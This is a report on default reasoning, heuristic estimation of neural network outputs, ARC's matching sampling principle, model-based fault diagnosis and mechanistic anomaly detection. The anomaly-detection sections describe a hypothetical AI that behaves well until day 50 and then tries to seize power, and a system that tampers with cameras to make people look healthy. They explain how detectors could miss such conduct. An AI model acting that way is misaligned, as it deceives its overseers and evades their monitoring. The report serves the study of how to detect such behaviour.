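Horty warned against "wishful formalization", in which we adjust the premises until the logic gives the answer we want. Prakken agrees that this is a danger and asks for general criteria, such as whether the conflict is between sources of information. In *On Floating Conclusions*, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023) add a criterion. They accept floating conclusions by default, but reject them if the conflict discredits the sources or if there is a plausible compromise from which the conclusion doesn't follow. If Anna says that a cup is red and Ben says that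 it is yellow, it may be orange. We therefore shouldn't conclude that it has a primary color, but we can conclude that its color has a longer wavelength than blue.

We can check the yacht example with probabilities. Suppose each parent may or may not leave the man their money, and the four combinations are equally likely. Each sibling reports the right combination 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random.

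| | Brother's letter alone | Both letters |
|---|---|---|
| The siblings' errors are independent | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| There is also a 1% chance that the parents misled both, making the letters worthless | 99.4% | 93% |

The figures are the probability that he inherits at least half a million dollars. If the errors are independent, the sister's letter makes the inheritance slightly more likely, so Horty's doubts would be misplaced. But if a common cause could have misled both siblings, the conflict between their accounts is strong evidence that it misled them. This supports Prakken's diagnosis, because the result depends on whether the conflict is evidence against both sources.

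### When to accept and when to use a number

Whether the man should pay the deposit also depends on its size. At a probability of 93 percent, the deposit is worth paying if it is less than about 13 times what he would gain by getting the yacht. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Horty suggested in 1994 that floating conclusions are acceptable when mistakes do little harm compared with the value of having a conclusion. The man can use the same probability for any deposit, without having to reconsider it when the stakes change, as he would with a belief.

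We therefore need numbers for bets, insurance and medical treatment, where an unlikely outcome may matter a lot. Pollock makes the related point that we can choose at random between two picnic sites that seem equally good, but a doctor shouldn't pick at random between two equally supported diagnoses and act on the choice, because treating the wrong disease may be worse than doing nothing. We also need numbers for long arguments, because the beliefs don't record how much risk has accumulated.

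Acceptance is more useful when we need a definite answer or a premise for further reasoning. A court has to convict or acquit, and a planner can't keep every possibility open. Doyle (1982) examines how people and programs jump to conclusions when they have to act without solid knowledge. The standard for acceptance can depend on the purpose. Schuster and colleagues describe a man caught with stolen jewelry who must have either stolen it or bought it from the thief. By their account, a German court can convict him of the lesser offense, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which offense he committed.

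Reasoning with numbers still requires accepting some assumptions, because every calculation relies on a model. Someone who never considered that the parents might have misled both siblings would calculate a 99.8 percent chance of an inheritance. That figure accounts for chance errors by the siblings, but not for a shared cause of error that the person overlooked.

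## Estimating a neural network's behavior by presumed independence

The 99.8 percent figure in the inheritance example accounted for chance, but not for a connection nobody had thought of. Christiano and colleagues make the same distinction for estimates of mathematical quantities, such as the average output of a neural network. They call this kind of estimation defeasible reasoning and ask whether it can have rules as exact as those of proof.

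Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If we presume that the primality of x and the primality of x + 2 are independent, we should expect about 1.2 such pairs starting between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, and chance alone would produce four or more about 3 percent of the time. But we also overlooked that if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on partly cancels this effect, so the estimate rises by only about 30 percent, to 1.6. The probability of four or more pairs is then about 7 percent. Neither percentage accounts for corrections we haven't noticed.

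Such corrections can be drastic. The same kind of reasoning gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, and predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. The real reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Mathematicians showed that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. But for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the method predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart. Euler had conjectured that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

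### Heuristic estimators and their six properties

A proof checker accepts a valid proof and otherwise has no opinion. A heuristic estimator always returns a number. It takes a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It has to accept several arguments at once because any of them may undermine another. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

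- Constants: the estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Linearity: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y, given the same arguments.
- Respect for proofs: if we can prove that X is at least 0, some argument keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments we add.
- Irrelevance: an argument that has nothing to do with X doesn't change the estimate of X.
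- Order and repetition: rearranging or repeating the arguments makes no difference.
- Presumption of independence: if no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think that X and Y are related".

Simple estimators can fail these tests. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint of whatever bounds we have proved, and all we can prove about A and B is that each is 0 or 1. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) all lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of ½, and the four estimates add up to 2. This violates linearity, because exactly one of the products is 1 and so their sum is 1. If we presume that A and B are independent, each product gets an estimate of ¼, and the estimates add up to 1.

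In 2022 the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. They deliberately did not require that more arguments always improve the estimate. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1, we might estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1 and the new estimate is further off than the old one. Someone could therefore mislead us by choosing which arguments to show us.

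*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Neyman and others, 2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it has only some of the arguments, its estimate of the answer it will give once it has the rest should equal its present answer. Judy Benjamin failed a similar test when she could predict, before hearing the officer's figure, that it would lower her probability of being in Red territory. The requirement is appealing, but it is hard to tell whether a given estimator meets it.

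### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and colleagues suggest logical circuits as a test case and give an example with three input bits. The following circuit produces their figures. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

D = z₁ XOR z₃

A₁ = (z₁ OR z₂) AND D

A₂ = (z₂ OR z₃) AND D

output = A₁ XOR A₂

If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, how often is the output 1? We can work through the gates and treat the inputs to each one as independent. Each OR gate is 1 with probability 3/4, and D with probability 1/2, so A₁ and A₂ each get 3/8. The output is 1 if one of them is 1 and the other is 0:

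3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64.

The true value is 2/8, because the output is 1 only for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The figure of 3/8 was correct for both AND gates. The mistake was to treat A₁ and A₂ as independent, when both depend on D.

We can correct it in stages. The probability that the output is 1 is 3/8 + 3/8, minus twice the probability that A₁ and A₂ are both 1.

| What we have noticed | Both AND gates are 1 | Output is 1 |
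|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9/64 | 30/64 |
| Both AND gates use D | 18/64 | 12/64 |
| The OR gates also share z₂, and z₁ and z₃ differ whenever D is 1 | 16/64 | 16/64 |

The first correction goes too far, and the second brings the estimate to the true value of 2/8. We could have tried all eight inputs in a circuit this small, but that wouldn't be possible with 300 inputs, and an estimator would need a way to decide which relations to track.

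### Propagating means and covariances

Mean propagation estimates the average of each intermediate value in any calculation from the averages of the values that feed into it, presuming independence wherever the calculation multiplies them. Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of values varies together. In a neural network, it treats the values in each layer as jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian has the maximum entropy for the given means and covariances, so it adds no further relations between the units.

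Suppose a network's input X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. One unit outputs U, which equals X if X is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs V, which equals −X if X is negative and 0 otherwise. Each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A third unit computes U − V and replaces negative results with zero. If we treat U and V as independent, U − V has a variance of 0.682, and if we also approximate U − V as Gaussian, we estimate the third unit's average output as 0.329. But U and V are never positive together, so their covariance is −0.159. Including the covariance raises the variance of U − V to 1 and the estimate to 0.399, which is exactly right because U − V equals X.

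The Gaussian assumption works less well for a unit that computes U + V, which is the absolute value of X and so is never negative. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is negative 9 percent of the time. If the unit replaces negative totals with zero, the estimate is 0.824 instead of the true 0.798.

We can improve the estimate by tracking more than means and covariances, which are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. The third order measures, among other things, how lopsided a distribution is. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order and treats the rest as zero.

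This can produce impossible results. Let X now be a random waiting time minus its average, with an exponential distribution scaled to have a variance of 1. Its third cumulant is 2 and its fourth is 6. If we keep the first three and drop the fourth, the average of X³ is 2, which is correct, but the average of X⁴ comes out as 3 instead of 9. Now consider a square:

(X² − 2X − 1)² = X⁴ − 4X³ + 2X² + 4X + 1.

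The estimated average is 3 − 8 + 2 + 0 + 1 = −2, while the true average is 4. A square can't be negative, so the estimate violates respect for proofs. Replacing −2 with 0 would violate linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms still add up to −2. Christiano and colleagues report that their own estimator for circuits often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1, and they consider it inadequate.

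### The matching sampling principle

Sampling a network's outputs on random inputs works for any network, but measuring rare events this way takes an enormous number of runs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Observing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring each separately takes about three million in total. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

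The center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding a network's structure is always at least as good as sampling. Take a type of network whose output depends on its weights θ, a context c and a random input x. The principle states that there is an estimator for this type such that, for any weights θ, some explanation π no longer than roughly the weights themselves lets the estimator meet three conditions for every tolerance ε:

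1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no greater than that of taking 1/ε² samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

If there were no context, π could state the network's average output. A short explanation can't list the answers for a huge number of contexts, so it has to describe the structure that produces them. Another version of the principle requires that we can find π in about the time it takes to train the network.

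A mechanistic estimator must not extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 inputs and it outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output for only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs, and the estimated average for the rest is still 0. If n is 20, the result is about 0.0001.

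This is an absurd answer to the question of what the network usually does, and Christiano and colleagues accept that 1,000 sampled outputs of 1 would be more convincing than any heuristic argument. But they argue that sampling shows that a reason for the outputs exists without revealing it. The center wants to find the reason because a capable system might behave well on every input we test and badly on others.

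The restriction doesn't always make estimates worse. Suppose only ten of the input bits matter, so there are 1,024 cases, and the outputs are as irregular as coin tosses. With time for 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator can run half the cases and count ½ for each of the rest. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. But if 90 percent of the outputs are 1 and the estimator has been given no explanation of this bias, it estimates the proportion of 1s at about 0.7, while sampling gives about 0.9. The principle therefore depends on every such bias having a short explanation.

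### Results so far

In 2026 Wu and colleagues showed that cumulant propagation can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights. For a fixed number of layers of width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε, while cumulant propagation needs time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It sometimes estimated the probability of an event 100 times too rare for a comparable sample to detect, with an error of under 30 percent. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimized the code.

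Random weights make the problem easier because each unit adds up many nearly unrelated contributions, so its total is close to Gaussian. The Alignment Research Center expects training to make particular higher-order relations important, and the estimator would need advice on which ones to track. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other random problems. One is to estimate how often a random point lies on the positive side of k random planes through the origin. Presuming independence gives 2⁻ᵏ, and the method then corrects for the angles between the planes. None of these problems has learned weights, so they don't test whether we can find explanations of what a network has learned.

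The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited outsiders to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed computing budget. Entrants could use any method, but the center strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. AIcrowd, the platform that ran the contest, scored entries by squared error, with a discount for using less than the full budget.

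The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. This confirms that depth is a serious problem for existing algorithms, but it doesn't refute the center's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithm. For the second phase, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, and the organizers don't appear to have published a final ranking by early December.

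### What "mechanistic" means

The main term in the principle still has no formal definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the idea with the Liouville function λ(i). This function is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. We want its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

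Suppose we calculate λ for 1,000 random numbers, and 520 of the values are +1. Sampling gives an average of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could presume that the values are +1 half the time and unrelated to each other, which gives an initial estimate of 0. The 1,000 known values then change that estimate only to 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Both methods can use the same random numbers, so an estimate can use randomness and still be mechanistic. The mechanistic estimate is much closer in this case, since the values up to a billion add up to only about −25,000, an average of −0.000025.

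The account says that the presumption that the values are unrelated is unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026, implies that for any δ > 0, the sum of the first N values is at most a constant times N^(½+δ). This is close to what N independent coin tosses would produce, so 0 is a good default estimate for the sum. But the hypothesis doesn't imply that the values are independent. For instance, it doesn't imply that λ(i) and λ(i + 1) agree half the time, which is a case of a separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla.

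The center had hoped to replace "mechanistic" with a formal test. The squared error of sampling after m samples is proportional to 1/m, so its sum over all m is infinite. If there were always a mechanistic estimator whose squared errors had a finite sum, researchers and AI systems could search for estimators with that property. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that several of their estimators have it, but that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture that such an estimator always exists. They checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Lean. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator match sampling, and they regard it as a small setback for the wider program. The test was also too permissive, because some methods that spread their sample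 points evenly pass it but aren't mechanistic.

### Objections and replies

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, published a series of posts in 2025 on obstacles to the center's program. The center introduced the series on its own site. The posts cover finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating very small probabilities.

In a 2026 account, the center's researcher acknowledges that the center doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe a network's structure to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The center's current idea is to use compression to find explanations. A short program and a random seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, but running the program means repeating the training. An explanation might therefore be a series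 of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

Cryptography raises a further difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals only which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless. The center proposes following the training process and recording structure as it forms. This answers the objection for developers who control the whole training run, but not for someone who receives only the finished weights.

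Another objection is that nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for homework help. The center's researcher replies that it is acceptable to learn about the inputs by sampling, because training may have shaped the model to fool us but hasn't shaped the world that way. This seems right for most inputs, though not for those written by people trying to make the system fail.

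A deeper objection is that statistical and logical arguments do not combine. A standard statistical model of the primes treats them as a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. We could try to improve it by proving facts about the primes and considering only the random sets that fit those facts. Christiano and colleagues point out that this lets us reach any conclusion we like. For example, we can prove this statement by checking its second half:

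There are no twin primes between one and two million, or the primes up to 100,000 are exactly those in the published tables.

In the random model, the first half of the statement has a probability of about e^(−4,900). The second half specifies so many numbers exactly that its probability is far lower, around e^(−30,000). Almost all the random sets that fit the statement therefore have no twin primes between one and two million, although there are really thousands. Pollock's coin argument against Jerome's having the disease used "or" in a similar way, and he could exclude that argument only by appealing to projectibility, which he couldn't define.

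Statistical arguments can sometimes be combined. Suppose we want the total weight of all the round trips that visit every town on a map once, where a trip's weight is the product of its roads' weights. One estimate uses the average weight of the roads leaving each town, and another uses the average weight of the roads entering it. Christiano and colleagues combine them by presuming independence again, which means multiplying the two estimates and dividing by a cruder one based on all the roads. Pollock's Y-function combines odds in the same way. If a few roads have very large weights, the combined estimate can be worse than the crude one, because the calculation doesn't account for the chance of picking the same road twice. Once they correct for this, the combined estimate is usually better than either of the two original estimates.

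The matching sampling principle requires only that an estimator's errors be small on average. This avoids part of the problem, because the estimator doesn't have to respect every proof or be linear. An estimator could satisfy the principle and still give a slightly negative estimate for the average of a square.

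## Diagnosing faults and detecting anomalies in mechanisms

An estimate of a network's average output doesn't show whether the network produced a particular output in its usual way. Engineers face a similar question when a device gives a wrong output and they want to know which of its parts has stopped working as designed. In the 1980s, AI researchers answered this question with a kind of default reasoning that presumes every part works and withdraws the presumption for as few parts as possible.

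### Diagnosis as a smallest set of faults

Medical programs such as MYCIN used rules of thumb, collected from experts, that linked symptoms to their usual causes. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, set out a method that needs only a description of the design and some observations. The system description, SD, specifies how the components connect and how each behaves if it isn't abnormal. For a multiplier m, it includes

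multiplier(m) ∧ ¬ab(m) → out(m) = in₁(m) × in₂(m).

Nothing in this sentence restricts what a broken multiplier does. If the observations, OBS, contradict the assumption that no component is abnormal, at least one component must be. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {ab(c) : c is in Δ} ∪ {¬ab(c) : c is not in Δ}

is consistent. In words, we can suppose that the parts in Δ are broken and all the others work, and no smaller set contained in Δ would do. Default logic gives the same result. If each component has the default ": ¬ab(c) / ¬ab(c)", every extension corresponds to a diagnosis.

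Testing every set of components takes too long for a large device, so Reiter used conflict sets, an idea from Johan de Kleer. A conflict set is a set of components that can't all be working, given the observations. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. Every conflict set includes a broken component, so the broken components form a hitting set. Conversely, the components outside a hitting set contain no complete conflict set, so they can all be working.

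### Three multipliers and two adders

The standard example is a small circuit that de Kleer and Williams (1987) analyzed in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* using a program called the General Diagnostic Engine.

| Part | What it computes | Value if every part works |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M₁ | X = 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Multiplier M₂ | Y = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Multiplier M₃ | Z = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Adder A₁ | F = X + Y | 12 |
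| Adder A₂ | G = Y + Z | 12 |

We measure the two outputs and find that F is 10 and G is 12. The prediction that F is 12 depends on M₁, M₂ and A₁, so {M₁, M₂, A₁} is a conflict set.

There is a second conflict, although G has the value we expected. If M₁ works, X is 6. If A₁ works too, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4. If M₃ works, Z is 6, and if A₂ works, G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {M₁, M₃, A₁, A₂} is also a conflict set, whether or not M₂ works. Every other conflict set contains at least one of these two.

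M₁ and A₁ each belong to both conflict sets, so either one is a diagnosis by itself. M₂ belongs only to the first, so a diagnosis that includes it also needs a member of the second. Adding M₁ or A₁ wouldn't give a minimal set, so the remaining minimal diagnoses are {M₂, M₃} and {M₂, A₂}.

| Diagnosis | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| {M₁} | M₁ outputs 4 |
| {A₁} | A₁ adds 6 and 6 and outputs 10 |
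| {M₂, M₃} | M₂ outputs 4 and M₃ outputs 8 |
| {M₂, A₂} | M₂ outputs 4, and A₂ adds 4 and 6 and outputs 12 |

Of the 32 possible sets of broken parts, 27 are consistent with the observations, and each of those contains at least one of these four diagnoses.

The reasoning is nonmonotonic. If we measure only F, the diagnoses are {M₁}, {M₂} and {A₁}. M₃ and A₂ work in all three, so a sceptical reasoner concludes that they work. After measuring G, the reasoner has to withdraw that conclusion, even though G has the value a healthy circuit would produce.

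Reiter's algorithm finds the diagnoses without listing all the conflict sets first. It calls a theorem prover to find one conflict set, say {M₁, M₂, A₁}, then treats each member as broken in turn and checks whether the remaining parts contain another conflict set. If M₁ or A₁ is broken, the remaining parts contain none. If M₂ is broken, the prover finds {M₁, M₃, A₁, A₂}, and the algorithm then treats M₃ or A₂ as broken too. This takes six calls to the prover. The algorithm finds smaller diagnoses first, so an engineer who considers triple faults too unlikely can stop it after the pairs.

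### Choosing the next measurement

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer any of the four diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams also use the probability that each part fails, which a manufacturer may know, and assume that parts fail independently. If every part has a 1 percent chance of being broken, the probability that only M₁ is broken is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.96 percent. Any particular pair is 99 times less likely to be the only broken parts. When we discard the sets of broken parts that the measurements rule out and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, M₁ alone and A₁ alone each have a probability of 47.8 percent.

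The program then chooses the measurement that will, on average, leave the least entropy among the diagnoses, which is roughly the one whose result is hardest to predict. On a scale where 1 means a useless measurement and lower is better, X scores 0.28, Y 0.94 and Z 0.97. X should be 4 if M₁ is the broken part and 6 if A₁ is. Y and Z should be 6 under both diagnoses, so measuring either would reveal little.

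De Kleer and Williams tried the method on an unusual double fault, in which M₂ outputs 2 less than it should and A₂ outputs 2 more.

| Result of each measurement | Most probable diagnoses | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| F = 10 | {M₁}, {M₂}, {A₁} | 32.3% |
| G = 12 | {M₁}, {A₁} | 47.8% |
| X = 6 | {A₁} | 94.2% |
| Y = 4 | {M₂, M₃}, {M₂, A₂} | 48.8% |
| Z = 6 | {M₂, A₂} | 97.0% |

De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate's probability reaches a threshold such as 90 percent, and they recommend a higher threshold when a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. An engineer who used the 90 percent threshold here would have stopped after the third measurement and replaced A₁, which was working. The probabilities also depend on the assumption that faults are independent. If a power surge can damage several parts at once, pairs of faults should have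 higher initial probabilities, but estimating how much higher would require a lot of data.

### Adding models of how parts fail

A method that describes only correct behavior can detect unforeseen faults, but it also allows absurd ones. Suppose two bulbs are wired in parallel to a battery, and only one is lit. The obvious diagnosis is that the dark bulb is broken, but a second minimal diagnosis is that the battery is dead and the lit bulb is broken in a way that makes it shine without power. In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989), de Kleer and Williams complained that most existing methods treated a bulb as no more likely to burn out than to stay lit permanently, even when disconnected.

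One remedy is to describe how a part can fail. If broken bulbs never light, the lit bulb must be working, so the battery must be too, and only the obvious diagnosis remains. In *"Physical Negation": Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*, Struss and Dressler (1989) present GDE+, a program that can show in this way that parts are working.

De Kleer and Williams's second program, Sherlock, gives each component a set of modes, each with its own probability. An inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, can be good, stuck at 1, stuck at 0, or in an unknown mode with no predicted output. Suppose a 0 enters a chain of three inverters, so the last should output 1, but it outputs 0. Without the fault modes, all three are equally suspect. If inverters nearly always fail by sticking at 1, the middle one is probably faulty, because the first and third should output 1 anyway.

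The unknown mode allows for faults that nobody has described. Earlier programs that relied on a fixed list of faults would make useless measurements or give up when a fault wasn't on the list. But if the lit bulb has an unknown mode, we can't prove that it works, only that a fault is improbable. Peter Struss opposed both the unknown mode and the use of probabilities. Adding modes also increases the number of possible combinations, from 2ⁿ for n components with two modes each to 4ⁿ if each has four. Sherlock therefore concentrates on the most probable combinations, and its designers tested it on circuits of up to 400 gates with four modes each.

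### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft on its way to an asteroid. Remote Agent included Livingstone, a diagnosis system that Williams had helped to develop. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how it worked. Livingstone used models of each component's modes to find a combination of modes consistent with both the commands sent to the hardware and the sensor readings. It could therefore infer the state of a component that no sensor measured directly. It used the same models to recommend ways to repair or work around faults.

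Engineers simulated all the faults, although they looked real to the Remote Agent software. The planned faults included a failed sensor, a camera switch stuck on, a communication failure and a thruster valve stuck closed. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that an unexpected problem ended a two-day run early, when Remote Agent had met about 70 percent of its objectives. A little over two days later, Remote Agent met the remaining objectives in a new six-hour run with three simulated failures.

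Bernard and colleagues report that Remote Agent met all its objectives "in spite of a couple of bugs". Livingstone's objectives were to confirm that commands had taken effect, to detect, locate and recover from failures, and to accept corrections from the ground. The experiment showed that model-based diagnosis can run on a spacecraft with a 20-megahertz processor. It did not measure how often Livingstone would correctly diagnose a real fault, because the engineers chose the test faults and had models of the components involved.

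### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

In the double fault above, G had the correct value, 12, only because two errors canceled. If nobody had measured F, nothing would have seemed wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to catch outputs like this in neural networks. The idea is to find a heuristic explanation of why a network behaves well on a set of trusted inputs, then flag any new input whose output the explanation doesn't account for.

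Mark Xu, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explained the idea in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A factory can detect faulty products by measuring them and discarding the unusual ones. This doesn't work if a system can tamper with the measurements, for example by making cameras show people as healthy regardless of what has happened to them. Xu hoped to detect that the system was producing the reassuring pictures in a new way, without having to know in advance what tampering looks like.

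Filan suggested a hard case in which an AI system checks each day whether it is before day 50. If so, it behaves well, and if not, it tries to seize power. Its developers train it on days 1 to 40 and then deploy it. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behavior in training would have to include the step "this check always returns true". On day 50 that step fails, so we can flag the system's output without knowing what it will do next.

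But the result depends on how the explanation describes the mechanism.

| Explanation of the good behavior | Flags day 45? | Flags day 50? |
|---|---|---|
| The day was between 1 and 40 | yes | yes |
| The check for "before day 50" returned true | no | yes |
| The system compares the date with day 50 and acts on the result | no | no |

The first explanation leads to a false alarm, and with the third the danger goes undetected. Xu wanted the second, but acknowledged that his approach could also flag a system just for encountering the year 2024 for the first time. He hoped that a system adding larger numbers than before by the same method would count as doing the same thing. Filan objected that someone learning chess reasons as before only in a very general sense, and that at that level of generality, a system that always waits for a chance to seize power is also doing the same thing throughout.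 Xu agreed that this was a valid objection.

False alarms are easier to control if new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. Xu suggested that with a million trusted inputs, we could flag everything new and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. This is right for a single check. The chance that it gives the same result a million times and then a different one is at most one in 1,000,001, because the exception is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. But with 10,000 such checks, false alarms could affect up to about 1 percent of inputs.

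### Tests on language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a practical version of the idea on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. They trained detectors on the models' internal features in one setting, then used them to flag substantially different cases in another. They tried many kinds of features and ways of scoring how unusual a case was. Some detectors separated the two kinds of cases well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task. They concluded that these methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

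A detector must be especially accurate when harms are rare. Suppose it catches 99 percent of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If one input in 100,000 is harmful, the detector will raise about a thousand false alarms for every harmful input it catches. These experiments also don't test the more ambitious version that Xu described, because measuring how unusual a network's features are doesn't require a formal explanation of its behavior.

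That version has made little progress. In the 2026 personal account of the Alignment Research Center's work, a researcher there writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that there is no serious evidence for it. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while the center studies why networks perform well. The account lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the center's plan, which is mainly to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is low enough.

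### Comparing the two

Both methods start from an account of normal behavior and look for cases that don't fit it, but they rely on very different information.

| | Consistency-based diagnosis | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of normal behavior | The designer's description | An explanation of behavior on trusted inputs |
| Parts | Named in advance, each with a known function | Someone has to find them |
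| Warning sign | An observation contradicts the description | The explanation doesn't account for the output |
| Probability of each fault | Often known from past failures | Usually unknown |
| Internal measurements | Often expensive, so the program chooses a few | Cheap for anyone who has the weights |
| Result | Sets of parts that may be broken | An input to investigate |

A designer chose M₁'s function before anyone built it, whereas training adjusts all of a network's weights together and assigns no function to any of them. We could treat each unit as a part, but the researcher at the Alignment Research Center argues that this would miss the main danger. A single unit can't deceive anyone, so deception would have to arise from interactions between units. We would need to divide the network into pieces that are harmless both individually and in combination. It is reasonable to assume that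 multipliers fail independently, but units that were trained together might not.

A discrepancy is also harder to interpret. De Kleer and Williams point out that engineers troubleshooting a device trust its description and attribute any mismatch to the device, whereas scientists testing a theory trust their observations and attribute it to the theory. A heuristic explanation of a network is closer to a theory than to a device description. If it doesn't account for an output, the network may be doing something new, or the explanation may have been incomplete from the start.

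We cannot determine from either method alone whether an unusual cause is harmful. In diagnosis, the designer's description defines what counts as a fault, but a fault may not affect the outputs we need, and a badly designed device can do harm even when every part works. In a network, a new mechanism may even be an improvement. Filan's example is an AI system that keeps people healthy by inventing new drugs, which it never did in training. Conversely, if the network already does something harmful on the trusted inputs, the explanation will include it as normal. Xu assumed that the trusted inputs contain no harmful behavior, so developers would have to establish that some other way. They would also have to examine each flagged case, unless they were willing to take the system offline and retrain it after every alarm.

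## Which accounts carry over to neural network explanations

The main difficulty in applying theories of default reasoning to neural networks is that most such theories leave nothing to presume about a network's average output. They close beliefs under logical consequence, and the exact average follows logically from the network's weights and a description of its inputs. Anyone who knows both therefore already counts as believing the average. A diagnostic program still has something to presume because it doesn't know which component has failed.

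Christiano and colleagues compare their heuristic estimators with maximum entropy and with earlier work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They don't discuss default logic, circumscription, belief revision or argumentation, and they don't apply maximum entropy to their own circuit example, so this report's comparisons on those points are new analysis.

### What logical closure does to the circuit

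In the earlier circuit with three input bits and six gates, presuming that each gate's inputs are independent gave 30/64 as the probability that the output is 1, but the true probability is 16/64. Each gate's rule is obvious to anyone who reads it, and the six rules together entail the true probability.

In circumscription, we might express the presumption as "unless a gate is abnormal, its two inputs are independent", and then minimize abnormality. Circumscription only selects among models in which the circuit's description is true, and in all of them the output is 1 for two of the eight inputs, so it gives 16/64 at once. It also identifies the last gate as the only abnormal one, because the inputs to each of the other five are independent. Default logic gives the same figure, since every extension contains everything that follows from the facts.

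The core rules of system P give the probability in two steps. Let A be the description of the circuit. Reflexivity gives A |~ A, and right weakening then gives A |~ "the probability is 16/64". If 30/64 were also a default conclusion from A, A's default conclusions would contradict each other, and every sentence would follow from A by default.

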